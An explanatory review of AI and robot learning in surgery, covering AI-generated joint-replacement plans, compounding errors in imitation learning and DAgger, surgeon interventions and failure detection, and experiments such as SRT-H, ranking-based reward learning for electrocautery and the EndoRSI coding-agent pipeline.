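Newer studies have given surgeons AI-generated plans, but few give much detail about how the surgeons changed them. In *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 study of hip replacement, surgeons could edit the software's plans but accepted every one unchanged. By comparison, the default knee plans that Okada and colleagues examined had a modification rate of 91.1%.

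That zero is hard to interpret. The hip plans may have been very good, but the surgeons could also adjust the implants during the operation, so they may have seen no need to correct the plans beforehand. The changes they made during operations, if someone recorded them, would be more informative for retraining than the approved plans.

In robotic knee replacement, *Software-based concordance analysis of a predictive surgical planning model* compared the gaps between the bones predicted under a model's plans with those predicted under the final plans that surgeons approved. These gaps affect how tight or loose the knee will be. The two sets were generally close, and surgeons corrected most of the model's outliers in the final plans. The model's plan therefore seems a reasonable first proposal if a surgeon checks it. However, the study did not measure how many rounds of editing the plans needed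 or how long they took. Software also calculated both sets of gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the knees would feel to patients.

*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, reports that accuracy in predicting the exact implant size ranges from about 40% for early models that used patients' demographic data to about 89% for recent models that used X-rays. The 2022 results of 82.2% and 85.0% are near the top of that range, but predicting the size in a surgeon's plan is a different task from predicting the size the patient receives.

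### A surgeon's preferences and a patient's outcome

The 2022 dataset contains no patient outcomes. A model that needed no corrections would plan exactly like its surgeon, whether or not that surgeon's patients did well.

Surgeons have distinctive planning styles. For his doctoral thesis, *Automation of preoperative planning for total knee arthroplasty using machine learning*, Lambrechts (2024) trained a model to predict which of 42 surgeons had planned a case from the sizes and positions of the implants. It was right 84% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing. He concludes that planning should be specific to the surgeon as well as the patient. That would save surgeons some editing. But if two surgeons would plan the same knee differently, and the difference affects the patient, at least one of them is choosing a worse plan.

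The 2022 paper suggests removing cases with poor patient-reported outcomes from the training data. This might help a little, but removing a case doesn't show what a better plan would have been. In the thesis, Lambrechts calls optimising patient-reported outcomes the biggest opportunity for machine learning in knee replacement.

The choice between common alignment styles may make little difference. *Robotic-assisted total knee replacement* (Baklola, Al-Bawah and colleagues, 2026) reviews meta-analyses that found no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes between kinematic and mechanical alignment. It also describes a meta-analysis of seven randomised trials, with 1,942 patients, in which robots improved alignment but did not significantly improve these outcomes. If these averages hold for most patients, copying a surgeon's preferred alignment is probably harmless, but carrying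 out the plan more accurately won't help them much. Some groups of patients may still do better with one style, even if the average shows no significant difference.

There is less direct evidence on AI planning. *Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning with patient-specific cutting guides* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 patients who had AI-assisted planning and printed guides with 11 who had conventional surgery. After six months, the AI group had a median score of 15 on a 100-point scale of symptoms and disability, against 17 for the conventional group (lower is better). Its median score for walking and climbing stairs was 80 out of 100, against 70. Overall leg alignment was no better. The surgeons had recommended AI planning mainly for more difficult knees, so the groups were not equivalent before surgery, and the effect of the planning can't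 be separated from that of the guides. The software also used fixed alignment targets, so the results don't show whether learning a surgeon's preferences helps.

*Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics* (2026), a review of the wider field, associates AI planning for hips and knees with operations about 12 minutes shorter, 40% fewer revisions to the plan during surgery and slightly better function afterwards. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Implant Positioning, Dislocation Risk Prediction, and Surgical Indications*, concludes that researchers have not adequately established a link between better technical performance and better outcomes for patients. The second conclusion is safer for models trained on surgeons' corrections, because none of these studies ran the randomised trial needed to test that link, which would compare such a model with an ordinary default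 plan and then follow the patients.

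## How errors compound over an operation, and what corrections change

When a robot acts on its own predictions during an operation, each step affects what its camera shows next. If it pulls the gallbladder the wrong way, the duct it was about to clip may slip out of view, and it then has to predict its next step from an image unlike any in its training videos. Knee planning doesn't have this problem across patients, because a wrong cutting depth in one plan has no effect on the next patient's scan.

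In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce what an expert did in recorded situations. They proposed a remedy called dataset aggregation (DAgger), in which the expert labels situations the learner itself has reached.

### Why plain imitation can cost εT²

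Plain imitation, or behavior cloning, trains a policy only on recordings of the expert. Let T be the number of steps in the operation, and let ε be the policy's error rate in situations the expert encounters. Each wrong step adds 1 to the policy's loss.

Until the robot makes a mistake, it stays in situations like those in the recordings, so its chance of going wrong at each step is about ε. After the first mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went. Its accuracy on the recordings doesn't tell us how it will do there, so in the worst case every remaining step is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 can then cost T steps, a first mistake at step 2 can cost T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives at most

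ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T.

Ross and colleagues give the limit as εT², about twice as much, because ε is an average across steps and the errors may be concentrated early. Suppose an operation has 17 steps and ε is 2%, but all the errors fall on the first step. The policy then gets that step wrong in 34% of operations. If each of those errors makes all 17 steps wrong, the average is 5.78 wrong steps per operation, which equals 0.02 × 17². If no mistake led to another, the average would be 0.34.

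A low error rate on recordings is therefore weak evidence that a robot can perform an operation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise warns that the success of current methods depends partly on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets.

### Dataset aggregation

DAgger first trains a policy to imitate an expert. The policy then performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. Developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the policy on all of it and repeat. In early rounds, they can let the expert make some decisions, since a poor policy may otherwise spend much time in situations that a better one would never reach.

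Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. With plain imitation, training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all very similar, so the policy had little chance to learn how to recover. DAgger added about 1,000 labels per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get free of one. DAgger collected labels for the moments when the policy was stuck. A surgical policy could also lack examples of recovery if, for example, the surgeons in its training videos almost never grasped the wrong tissue.

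The new labels lead to a better bound because ε now measures errors in the learner's own situations. To see why, imagine that the policy performs the first k steps and the expert finishes the operation. Start with k = 0 and raise it one step at a time to T. Each increase gives the policy one more step, which adds to the cost only if the policy disagrees with the expert there. Let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost when the expert does everything afterwards. There are T increases, so the total extra cost is at most

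uεT.

This bound grows in proportion to T as long as u stays small, which requires that the expert can recover from a mistake in a few steps. If a robot's instrument approaches a duct from a poor angle, a surgeon can pull back and try again, so u is perhaps one or two steps. If the robot cuts the main bile duct, no surgeon can get the operation back to where it was, so u can be as large as T and the bound is εT² again.

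The meaning of the bound also depends on how cost is defined. If cost only counts disagreements with the expert, u can never exceed 1, and a cut bile duct counts the same as a clumsy grasp. A low bound on that cost would be very weak evidence of how the patient fares.

The policy must also be able to fit the expert's labels in the situations it reaches, which may be harder than fitting the expert's tidy recordings. If its error rate in those situations were 6% instead of 2%, and u were 3, the bound for 17 steps would be 3.1, not much better than the 5.8 for plain imitation. The number of retraining rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also requires a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues guarantee this for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss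 generally isn't convex in its weights.

### Seventeen steps at 98%

The developers of the robot trained on the gallbladder dataset mentioned earlier used a form of DAgger. The dataset has 17 tasks. If a robot performed each of 17 steps correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete all 17 correctly in 0.98¹⁷, or about 71%, of operations.

If the robot recovers from 80% of its failures, only 0.4% of steps fail for good, and the success rate rises to 0.996¹⁷, or 93%. To do as well without recovery, the robot would have to make one-fifth as many mistakes, which means being 99.6% reliable at each step.

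Real errors probably aren't independent, partly because some patients are harder to operate on than others. In the next table, 90% of patients are ordinary and 10% are difficult, and the average reliability is still 98% per step:

| | Ordinary patients | Difficult patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability per step | 99.5% | 84.5% | 98% |
| All 17 steps succeed | 92% | 6% | 83% |
| The same, with 80% of failures recovered | 98% | 59% | 94% |

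More operations go perfectly than with independent errors (83% instead of 71%) because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer patients. But the robot would almost always fail in a difficult patient. The table also overstates recovery, since whatever made the anatomy confusing at the first attempt will usually still be there at the second.

One error can also cause the next. Suppose the 98% applies only until the first mistake, after which the robot gets half of the remaining steps wrong. The share of perfect operations is still 71%, but the average number of mistakes per operation rises from 0.34 to about 1.5. A developer who reported only the share of perfect operations would miss this increase.

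Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe an especially persistent error in self-driving cars. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking a moment later, so a policy can predict the recorded actions very well by repeating the previous one. When that policy drives the car, if it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. A surgical model that takes its own earlier predictions as input could keep predicting "dissection" for the same reason, even if it never moves an instrument.

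Training on the model's own outputs can help with compounding errors. Ross and colleagues trained a handwriting model that used the previous letter to help read the next. It read 83.6% of letters correctly when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger, which used the model's own guesses for the previous letter. The gain may be small because most of the input was the image of the current letter.

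### When recordings may be enough

Quadratic growth in loss is the worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain imitation can avoid it under certain conditions. They measure error as the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in the operation, rather than as a rate per step. A departure can ruin at most the whole operation, a loss of T, so the expected loss is at most T times that chance.

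In the 17-step example, the chance of at least one error is 29%. Doubling the length to 34 steps raises it to 50%, because the example keeps the error rate per step fixed. Foster and colleagues show that the chance of an error need not rise with length if developers train on the log loss, the −log p(y|x) introduced earlier. Their upper limit on the chance that the model departs from the expert depends on the number of demonstrated operations and the complexity of the set of possible policies, but not directly on length. The expected number of errors therefore grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions.

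The result requires a single model that shares its parameters across all the steps and can represent the expert's policy exactly, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues ensured an exact representation was possible in their experiments by using neural networks as the experts and giving the learner the same architecture. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the learner's loss of reward, measured on a scale that did not grow with length. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complex expert, and the learner did worse on them.

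Surgeons don't fit these conditions well, because they use information the model lacks and sometimes disagree about the next step. When the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² in the worst case, even with DAgger. When no available policy can match the expert, the leftover error can also bring back quadratic growth, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

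Corrections can still help a limited model. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first step is very hard to copy but a mistake there is easy to repair. A learner trained by plain imitation has to learn the hard step, while one trained with DAgger can do that step badly and learn the repair. The example is contrived, as they admit, but it seems closer to surgery than the case in which the model can copy the expert exactly.

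A policy can choose the same named step as a surgeon, but it will almost never output exactly the same angle or distance for a movement. A proof that relies on exact matches is therefore useless for movements, because nearly every output would count as wrong.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that small errors in movement can grow exponentially. It constructs problems in which a policy can have a tiny error on the expert's recordings, while its error in use grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of movement commands. The racing game used five commands per second, so 20 seconds would be 100 commands, and 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 130.

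This is surprising because disturbances in these systems die out by themselves. But the recordings fit two different systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell which system it is in, and a policy that copies one expert makes the other system unstable. This is a worst case, not an estimate for a surgical robot, although two tissues that look alike on video but differ in stiffness might create a similar ambiguity.

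The result applies to smooth policies that output one definite movement, possibly with a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found smaller errors in simulation with a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by gradually refining random noise. Executing 4 or 8 predicted movements before the next observation, known as action chunking, reduced the errors further. However, doing nothing beat every learned policy, because the system was stable. The disadvantage of chunking in surgery is that tissue can move or bleed between observations.

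More varied demonstrations can also prevent the growth in error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both this remedy and chunking. Deliberately varying a surgeon's movements would be reasonable in a simulator or on ex vivo tissue (tissue outside a living body), but hardly on a patient.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system is unstable, so that disturbances grow unless something corrects them, no method using only recordings can avoid exponential growth in errors in the worst case. Their proofs don't cover methods that go back to the expert for more labels, so there is still a good case for collecting corrections.

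### What shadow mode and interventions record

Data from shadow mode contains only situations that the surgeon created, so the model can't learn from it how to recover from its own mistakes. This matters little while the system only displays predictions and the surgeon ignores the wrong ones, but a lot if developers later let the same model control the robot.

More hours of shadow mode may not close the gap. Spencer and colleagues point out that a model can't learn from recordings what to do in situations the expert never reaches. They argue that training then requires an expert who can be queried as the model acts.

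But surgeons also make mistakes, and the recordings include their recoveries. Spencer and colleagues show that if the expert visits every situation the learner will reach, even rarely, a good simulator can make up for the difference in frequency without new expert labels. In the simplest version, if the robot loses its grip on tissue ten times as often as surgeons do, developers could give those recorded moments ten times the weight. This would cost less than collecting new corrections, but it requires a simulator that reproduces how tissue behaves and enough examples of surgeons getting into trouble.

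Interventions supply the missing situations because the robot was acting before the surgeon took control. They are also more practical than the original DAgger, in which the expert must say what they would do while someone or something else moves the instruments. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) notes that labeling actions without full control can be unsafe on a real robot. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), the policy acts until the expert sees it entering an unsafe situation and takes over. The software collects labels only while the expert has control, including the recovery.

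The data shows the situations that the robot's own actions lead to only until the surgeon takes over. Taking over is good for the patient, but the data can't show what would have happened if the robot had continued, so the model gets no labels for the worse situations that a missed mistake could lead to.

Corrections from late takeovers also miss the start of the error. Suppose a robot begins to drift at second 10 and the surgeon takes control at second 14. The surgeon's movements teach the model how to recover from its position at second 14, but nobody has labelled the four seconds in which it went wrong. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system for robot hands that avoids this by letting the operator send the robot back to any point in the previous five seconds and start the correction there. A surgical robot can't undo a cut, though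 it could perhaps retrace a movement through empty space.

The first moments after a takeover can also be poor training data, because the person may hesitate or jerk the controls. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, records whether a human or the policy produced each action. The patent's example table has no column for this. For this kind of correction, the system trains only on the human actions. It also filters out actions around the switch in control.

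### Who should trigger the takeover?

Either the surgeon or the robot can decide when the surgeon should take over. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) formally defines the difference. A human can base the decision on the situation, the robot's action and the action the human would have taken. The robot can use only the situation and its own action, since it has no access to the action the human would take.

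A surgeon can therefore catch a mistake that the robot makes with complete confidence. But the surgeon has to watch constantly and anticipate the robot's next movement, and a surgeon with automation bias may fail to correct the mistake. A robot that asks for help doesn't need constant attention, but it may fail to ask when it is confidently wrong and ask too often at other times. The two methods miss different errors, so a robot for real operations should probably have both, as the patented design does.

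The timing of a takeover also affects what the model learns. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies it as a key factor in the quality of corrections that the robot requests, and uses expert feedback to adjust it. If the robot asks too early, it mostly gets labels for situations it could already handle, and if it asks too late, the surgeon is left with a problem that may be hard to repair.

### An experiment on early failure detection

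*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested robot-triggered takeover on real tissue. A research version of the da Vinci robot had to pull a piece of ex vivo chicken or bovine tissue into a target shape. It used DeformerNet, a model that compares the current shape with the target and outputs a movement. The researchers had trained the model only in simulation, on a soft box.

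The researchers trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. Because all five were trained on the same examples, their outputs should mostly be similar on familiar tissue and differ more on unfamiliar tissue. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled the training cases, but in only one of 15 trials with bad grasping points, unusual tissue shapes or targets that needed several different movements.

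The amount of disagreement among the five models predicted failure poorly. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better predictor, because the models tended to converge more sharply in successful trials. Thompson and colleagues used 30 trials to set thresholds for this change, one for the instrument's position and one for its rotation. If the disagreement didn't fall far enough, the robot signalled for help and a person finished the task by remote control.

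They then ran 40 test trials, half on chicken and half on bovine tissue, without adjusting the thresholds for the bovine tissue. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of them (52.5%).

| Signal used | Failures caught, of 21 | Failures missed | Unnecessary requests, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Either one | 20 | 1 | 9 |

With position alone, the failure rate fell to 5% (2 of 40 trials), counting every takeover as a success. Across all 40 trials, the robot asked for help in 23 and completed 15 successfully by itself. Thompson and colleagues write that it could still work autonomously in about 78.9% of trials, but this percentage is 15 of the 19 trials in which it didn't need help.

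The improvement therefore came from a person doing more than half of the trials. The detector was still useful, because if the robot had asked for help in 23 trials chosen at random, about 9 failures would have remained instead of 2. But with only 21 failures to detect, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%, and a rate near the top of that range would be unacceptable for most surgical tasks.

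The detector also needs the robot to make one movement before it can measure the change. That is probably fine for pulling on tissue, where a surgeon can let go and start again. The detector would be no use for a cut, because the first movement may cause the harm.

The rotation threshold transferred better than the position threshold to a task with two robot arms, in which a person controlled one arm and the model controlled the other. In 10 trials, the position threshold triggered seven requests when only one was needed. The rotation threshold triggered only the needed request, but a single failure is too few to judge it by.

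Thompson and colleagues suggest that a robot could use interventions to improve its policy, but they did not retrain theirs on the takeovers. With the position threshold, the retraining data would have included human corrections from 19 trials that the robot was going to fail and 4 that it wasn't, but none from the two failures the robot didn't detect.

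## Three experiments with surgical robots trained on human feedback

Several research groups have trained surgical robots on human feedback. SRT-H, a robot that clips and cuts the gallbladder's duct and artery, learned partly from corrections in words. A robot for electrocautery, which cuts tissue with heat from an electric current, learned from rankings of imperfect attempts. EndoRSI, which steers an endoscope (a flexible tube with a camera), learned from attempts that people had marked as successes or failures. All three experiments took place in simulation, on artificial models or on tissue removed from the body.

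### A planner that gives instructions in words

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the robot's policy into two levels. A planner takes in the video and outputs an instruction in English, which a controller turns into instrument movements.

The planner outputs two instructions at a time. One names the task, such as "place second clip on left tube", and the other gives a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". The planner also outputs a yes-or-no flag that determines which instruction the controller receives. If the clip applier is about to close around both tubes, for example, the planner should switch the flag on so that the controller moves the applier sideways instead of placing the clip. Once the applier is in position, the planner should switch the flag off so that the controller can return to the task.

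According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the planner issues new instructions every three seconds, based on the five latest images from the main camera. The controller also uses cameras on the two instruments and generates about two seconds of movement at a time.

This division makes the robot easy to correct. A spoken sentence has the same form as the planner's output, so it can replace that output during the operation and later serve as a training label for the planner. The corrections are less precise, however, because the planner chooses among only 18 kinds of corrective movement, and "move the left arm a bit to the left", an example from The Robot Report, doesn't specify how many millimetres.

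### 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the demonstrations behind SRT-H, with 13,188 ordinary ones and 5,155 recoveries from errors, about 20 hours in all, on 34 pig gallbladders. It divides the clipping and cutting into 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips (three on each tube), two cuts, and eight simple withdrawals to a starting position, where a person can load a new clip or change the instrument.

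A duct can be cut only once, so the researchers used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors short of closing. This let them repeat each task many times on the same tissue and save the real clip or cut for the last repetition. They recorded about 540 demonstrations per gallbladder on average. The 18,000 demonstrations cover only 34 anatomies, so the data is less varied than one might expect from the total. The researchers also excluded about 10% of specimens because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched.

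Hansen and colleagues, who collected the data, write that two non-clinical research assistants gave the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. One assistant recorded 17,195 of the demonstrations, or 94%. Press accounts often credit surgeons instead. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*, for example, describes the robot as watching human surgeons.

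SRT-H therefore mostly imitates one research assistant following a fixed protocol. That may have made learning easier, because Foster and colleagues' guarantee for plain imitation requires a consistent expert. But the robot's success is not evidence that a model can learn from many surgeons with different habits.

The recoveries came from staged failures. According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the operator put the robot in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers, and then demonstrated how to recover and finish the task. In training, the flag was off for ordinary demonstrations and on for recoveries.

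Staging mistakes supplies the examples of recovery that ordinary recordings lack, without requiring anyone to run an unfinished policy. However, it covers only the mistakes that the operator thought of. If the robot often closed the clip applier slightly too early and nobody had staged that error, the recordings would contain no recovery from it. Dataset aggregation finds such errors because the policy makes them while it is running.

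### Retraining the planner on corrections

Kim and colleagues also used a form of dataset aggregation in which the expert's labels are sentences, adapting a method used with an earlier robot that learned from spoken corrections. A person watches the robot perform the task and tells it what to do differently. The controller follows the person's sentence instead of the planner's, and the software saves the sentence with the images. Developers then retrain the planner to output that instruction for similar images.

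A spoken correction takes a few seconds and leaves the speaker's hands free, whereas correcting the movement itself requires someone at the console. But retraining on spoken corrections changes only the planner, so the robot can learn when to use an instruction but not how to carry it out. If the controller overshoots when given the instruction "move left", choosing a better instruction may not help.

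In *SutureBot* (2025), a study of robotic suturing, the planner identified the right task 88.73% of the time on recorded data. The results were about the same when a human operator instructed the controller in the planner's place. This suggests that most of the remaining failures came from the controller. If so, correcting the planner would have achieved little. Suturing may be unusual in this respect because it requires very precise movements.

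Developers can correct the controller directly, but this takes more work. In *SurgeCount* (2026), a paper on a robot that counts surgical sponges, an operator took over whenever the policy began to fail and steered the robot back to a position from which it could continue. The researchers discarded the robot's failing movements and added only the operator's short corrections to the training data.

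It isn't clear whether surgeons gave any of SRT-H's spoken corrections, because Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* attributes the voice commands to "the team". This probably matters little for corrections like "move the left arm a bit to the left", because anyone can see that a gripper has missed, but it would matter a lot for a correction like "that is the wrong duct".

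Kim and colleagues tested what each part contributed by running the robot without corrective instructions, without the instrument cameras, without retraining on language corrections, and without the division into two levels. They compared success, duration and recovery from errors, and concluded that the two-level design improved recovery. Their abstract doesn't separate the effects of the retraining and the design, so the main result should not be credited to the spoken corrections alone.

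Success on whole operations is also a crude measure for such comparisons. If the full robot succeeds on eight gallbladders out of eight, a reduced version tested on another eight would have to fail on at least five for the difference to be statistically significant (p < 0.05 by Fisher's exact test). Counting recoveries within each operation gives more data, although errors in the same gallbladder aren't independent.

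### Eight successes out of eight

The full version of SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that weren't in its training data. Nobody took control of the instruments, but people loaded the clips and changed the tools while the robot paused. ZME Science reports an average of six self-corrections per operation, or about 48 across all 136 tasks.

The robot completed every operation despite the many corrections. If each correction had instead been an unrecoverable mistake, it would almost never have finished one. Some corrections may have been unnecessary, because the planner's flag was right only 95% of the time. Still, the number of corrections fits the earlier calculation, in which recovering from most errors raised the success rate as much as making far fewer of them.

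*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that SRT-H's planner chose the right task 97% of the time. This is hardly comparable with the 34.00% that GPT-4o achieved in predicting the next action in real gallbladder operations. SRT-H always clips the left tube three times, cuts it and then does the same on the right, so its planner mainly has to recognise how far the operation has got.

Choosing the right correction was harder. The planner chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing among 18 options. A wrong choice often does little harm, because the planner can issue a new instruction three seconds later and a gripper in empty space can move back. But a new instruction would not help if the scissors had already closed on the wrong tube.

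Eight successes are also too few to establish that the robot is safe. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 63% to 100%. The researchers would need about 300 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of operations. Surgeons in the US remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, according to the project page, so a 1% failure rate would mean about 7,000 failures a year.

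The robot also performed only the clipping and cutting. For the training data, people had already cleared away the tissue around the two tubes. Another robot arm held the gallbladder nearly upright, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out of the duct. The tissue did not bleed or move with breathing, although the researchers ran one demonstration with red dye in place of blood. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved the instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance but took nearly 41% longer.

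Members of the same laboratory have since begun testing harder anatomy. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) included cutting trials on ex vivo gallbladders in which the duct and artery had switched sides or still had tissue around them. Its policies learned from robot demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder and from the ImitateCholec videos, using movements that software estimated from the images. Adding the videos improved performance on real tissue, but the method does not use corrections.

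### Learning from rankings

When nobody can give a good demonstration, people can still judge which of two attempts is better. Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, used such rankings to train a robot. They fitted a reward function, which scores each situation, and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy by trial and error to achieve a high total score.

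Let R(o) be the reward for an observation o, which here combines a partial 3D image of the scene with the position of the instrument. An attempt's total score J is the sum of R over all its observations. The model's probability that attempt B is better than attempt A is

exp(J(B)) / [exp(J(A)) + exp(J(B))].

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded ranking. If A scores 1 and B scores 2, the model gives B a 73% chance of being better. The loss is then 0.45 bits if the ranking puts B first and 1.89 bits if it puts A first. In the second case, training raises the rewards along A's path and lowers those along B's.

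A ranking only requires one attempt to be better than another, so even poor attempts can be useful for training. If one poor attempt ends near the right place and another doesn't, the reward function can learn that being near that place is good. The policy can then go straight there, which neither attempt did. A policy trained by plain imitation would also copy the detours in the attempts.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. A ranking therefore doesn't show whether either attempt was acceptable. The label is the same whether B was slightly faster than a safe attempt A or scorched the bowel less badly than A did. Surgeons would have to record separately which attempts were dangerous.

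Karimi and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, the robot had to reach two spheres with its instrument, in either order. In the other, it had to find where a flap of tissue was attached to the surface below, using the flap's shape after lifting it. Learning from rankings beat pure imitation by 64.13% on the sphere task and 44.70% on the tissue task.

However, no person ranked the simulated attempts. A program generated them by moving the instrument partly towards the target and partly to random places. A formula then scored each attempt by how close the instrument came to the target, and the robot received only the resulting rankings, not the scores. The results therefore show what a robot can learn from consistent rankings. Human rankings would contain mistakes and disagreements, which would probably reduce the gains. The gains might also be smaller if the demonstrations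 were less random, because a robot trained by imitation would then have better examples to copy.

The number of comparisons needed is another concern. The researchers sampled 14,000 pairs for each task, but a person would not have to compare each pair separately, because the attempts came in sets of 30 and putting a set in order ranks all 435 of its pairs. Sorting a set takes at least 108 comparisons on average if all orders are equally likely, or about 3,200 for the 30 sets in the sphere task and 6,500 for the 60 sets in the tissue task. At ten seconds each, these would take about 9 and 18 hours. Fewer might suffice, since the sampled pairs were partly redundant.

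The people ranking the attempts might not need to be surgeons. Karimi and colleagues cite research in which untrained people assessed surgical skill from video quickly and accurately, and their ratings of basic robotic exercises correlated highly with experts' ratings. That would make rankings much cheaper than demonstrations. But spotting clumsy movements is easier than noticing that a smooth movement is heading for the wrong structure, so surgeons would probably still have to rank attempts that differ in safety.

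Reinforcement learning also reduces compounding error, because the policy trains in the situations its own actions produce. The researchers provided that experience by running 450 simulated robots at once, which would be impossible with patients. The learned reward can still be wrong in situations that none of the ranked attempts reached. If it is too high in one of them, the policy may learn to reach that situation, because it is trained to maximize reward.

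In a physical trial on ex vivo bovine muscle, the robot succeeded in five of seven attempts. The trial is a proof of concept, as the researchers say. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 29% to 96%, so the robot's reliability remains very uncertain.

### A coding agent that revises the policy

Kim and colleagues decided themselves how to use feedback to improve the policy. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave much of that work to a coding agent, an AI program that writes and modifies software. The agent studies the data and earlier results, writes a new version of the policy and proposes it for testing. A person authorises the test, which runs on separate software with safety limits. People also mark the outcome as a success, a failure or an emergency stop. The agent then uses the outcomes and recordings to write the next version.

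The task was to line up an endoscope with an opening and push it in. The agent had no demonstrations of this task. It started with recordings of two related skills: steering towards a target in an ex vivo pig stomach and moving through an artificial colon.

Accuracy on these recordings was misleading. A program that ignored the camera and repeated the last recorded movement had a lower error than any of the real policies. Spencer and colleagues described the same problem in self-driving cars.

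The researchers suggested combining the two skills by lining up the endoscope before advancing it. The agent found support for this in the recordings and wrote a policy that advanced once the endoscope had stopped bending much. On the physical robot, the endoscope lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds, and people had to stop all 16 attempts. Switching abruptly between the two skills caused the lunge, so the recordings contained nothing like it.

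The researchers then gave priority to a single policy that could learn to stop. The agent built it on a model that processes images and text, and produced four versions. Each made 21 attempts on an artificial model, or phantom:

| Version | New task experience used in training | Successes out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Gen1 | None; other skills and artificial examples of stopping | 2 |
| Gen2 | The two successes of Gen1 | 8 |
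| Gen3 | Successes and failures of Gen2 | 14 |
| Gen4 | A further update with successes and failures | 17 |
| Comparison policy | Only its own successes, over several rounds | 3 |

A failure is like a rejection of the whole attempt, so the agent needed a rule to turn it into alterations of particular movements. The rule selected the moments just before a failed attempt ended and those when the endoscope advanced while strongly bent. For these moments, it changed the desired forward movement to zero but kept the recorded steering.

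This uses a simple label efficiently. *SurgeCount* did the opposite and discarded the failing movements. But the agent had to guess at the alteration, since nobody had said what the robot should have done. If bad steering had caused a failure, the rule would have kept the bad steering in the training data and removed a harmless forward movement.

### How much did the failures help?

Ng and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to the failures alone. The instructions also changed between versions, and Gen2 received new settings for how the robot carried out movements. The comparison policy differed from these versions in both respects. The agent improved from Gen1 to Gen2 before it had used any failed attempts as training targets.

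Gen2 and Gen3 used the same movement settings, so comparing them is the most direct test of the role of failures. Successes rose from 8 to 14, but if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The difference between Gen4 and the comparison policy is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain.

Later tests on pig tissue helped separate these explanations. Gen4 did better than every other autonomous policy on each of six ex vivo specimens, which were tested in two groups of three. In the second group, it succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts, against 2 to 7 for the others. Giving the comparison policy Gen4's movement settings raised its successes from 4 to 7, so the settings may account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The policies also differed in their training instructions and starting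 points, which could also contribute to the gap. A controlled test would train two otherwise identical policies, one with the failures and one without.

Human operators, both experienced and novice, succeeded in all 21 attempts with the same specimens. The task was therefore easy for people, and a policy trained on a few dozen recordings of a novice doing it would be a useful comparison. If that policy matched Gen4, the repeated revisions would be a laborious substitute for demonstrations. Learning from failures would be more valuable for a task that people find hard to demonstrate.

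### What the feedback taught and what it cost

| Experiment | Feedback | What it taught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
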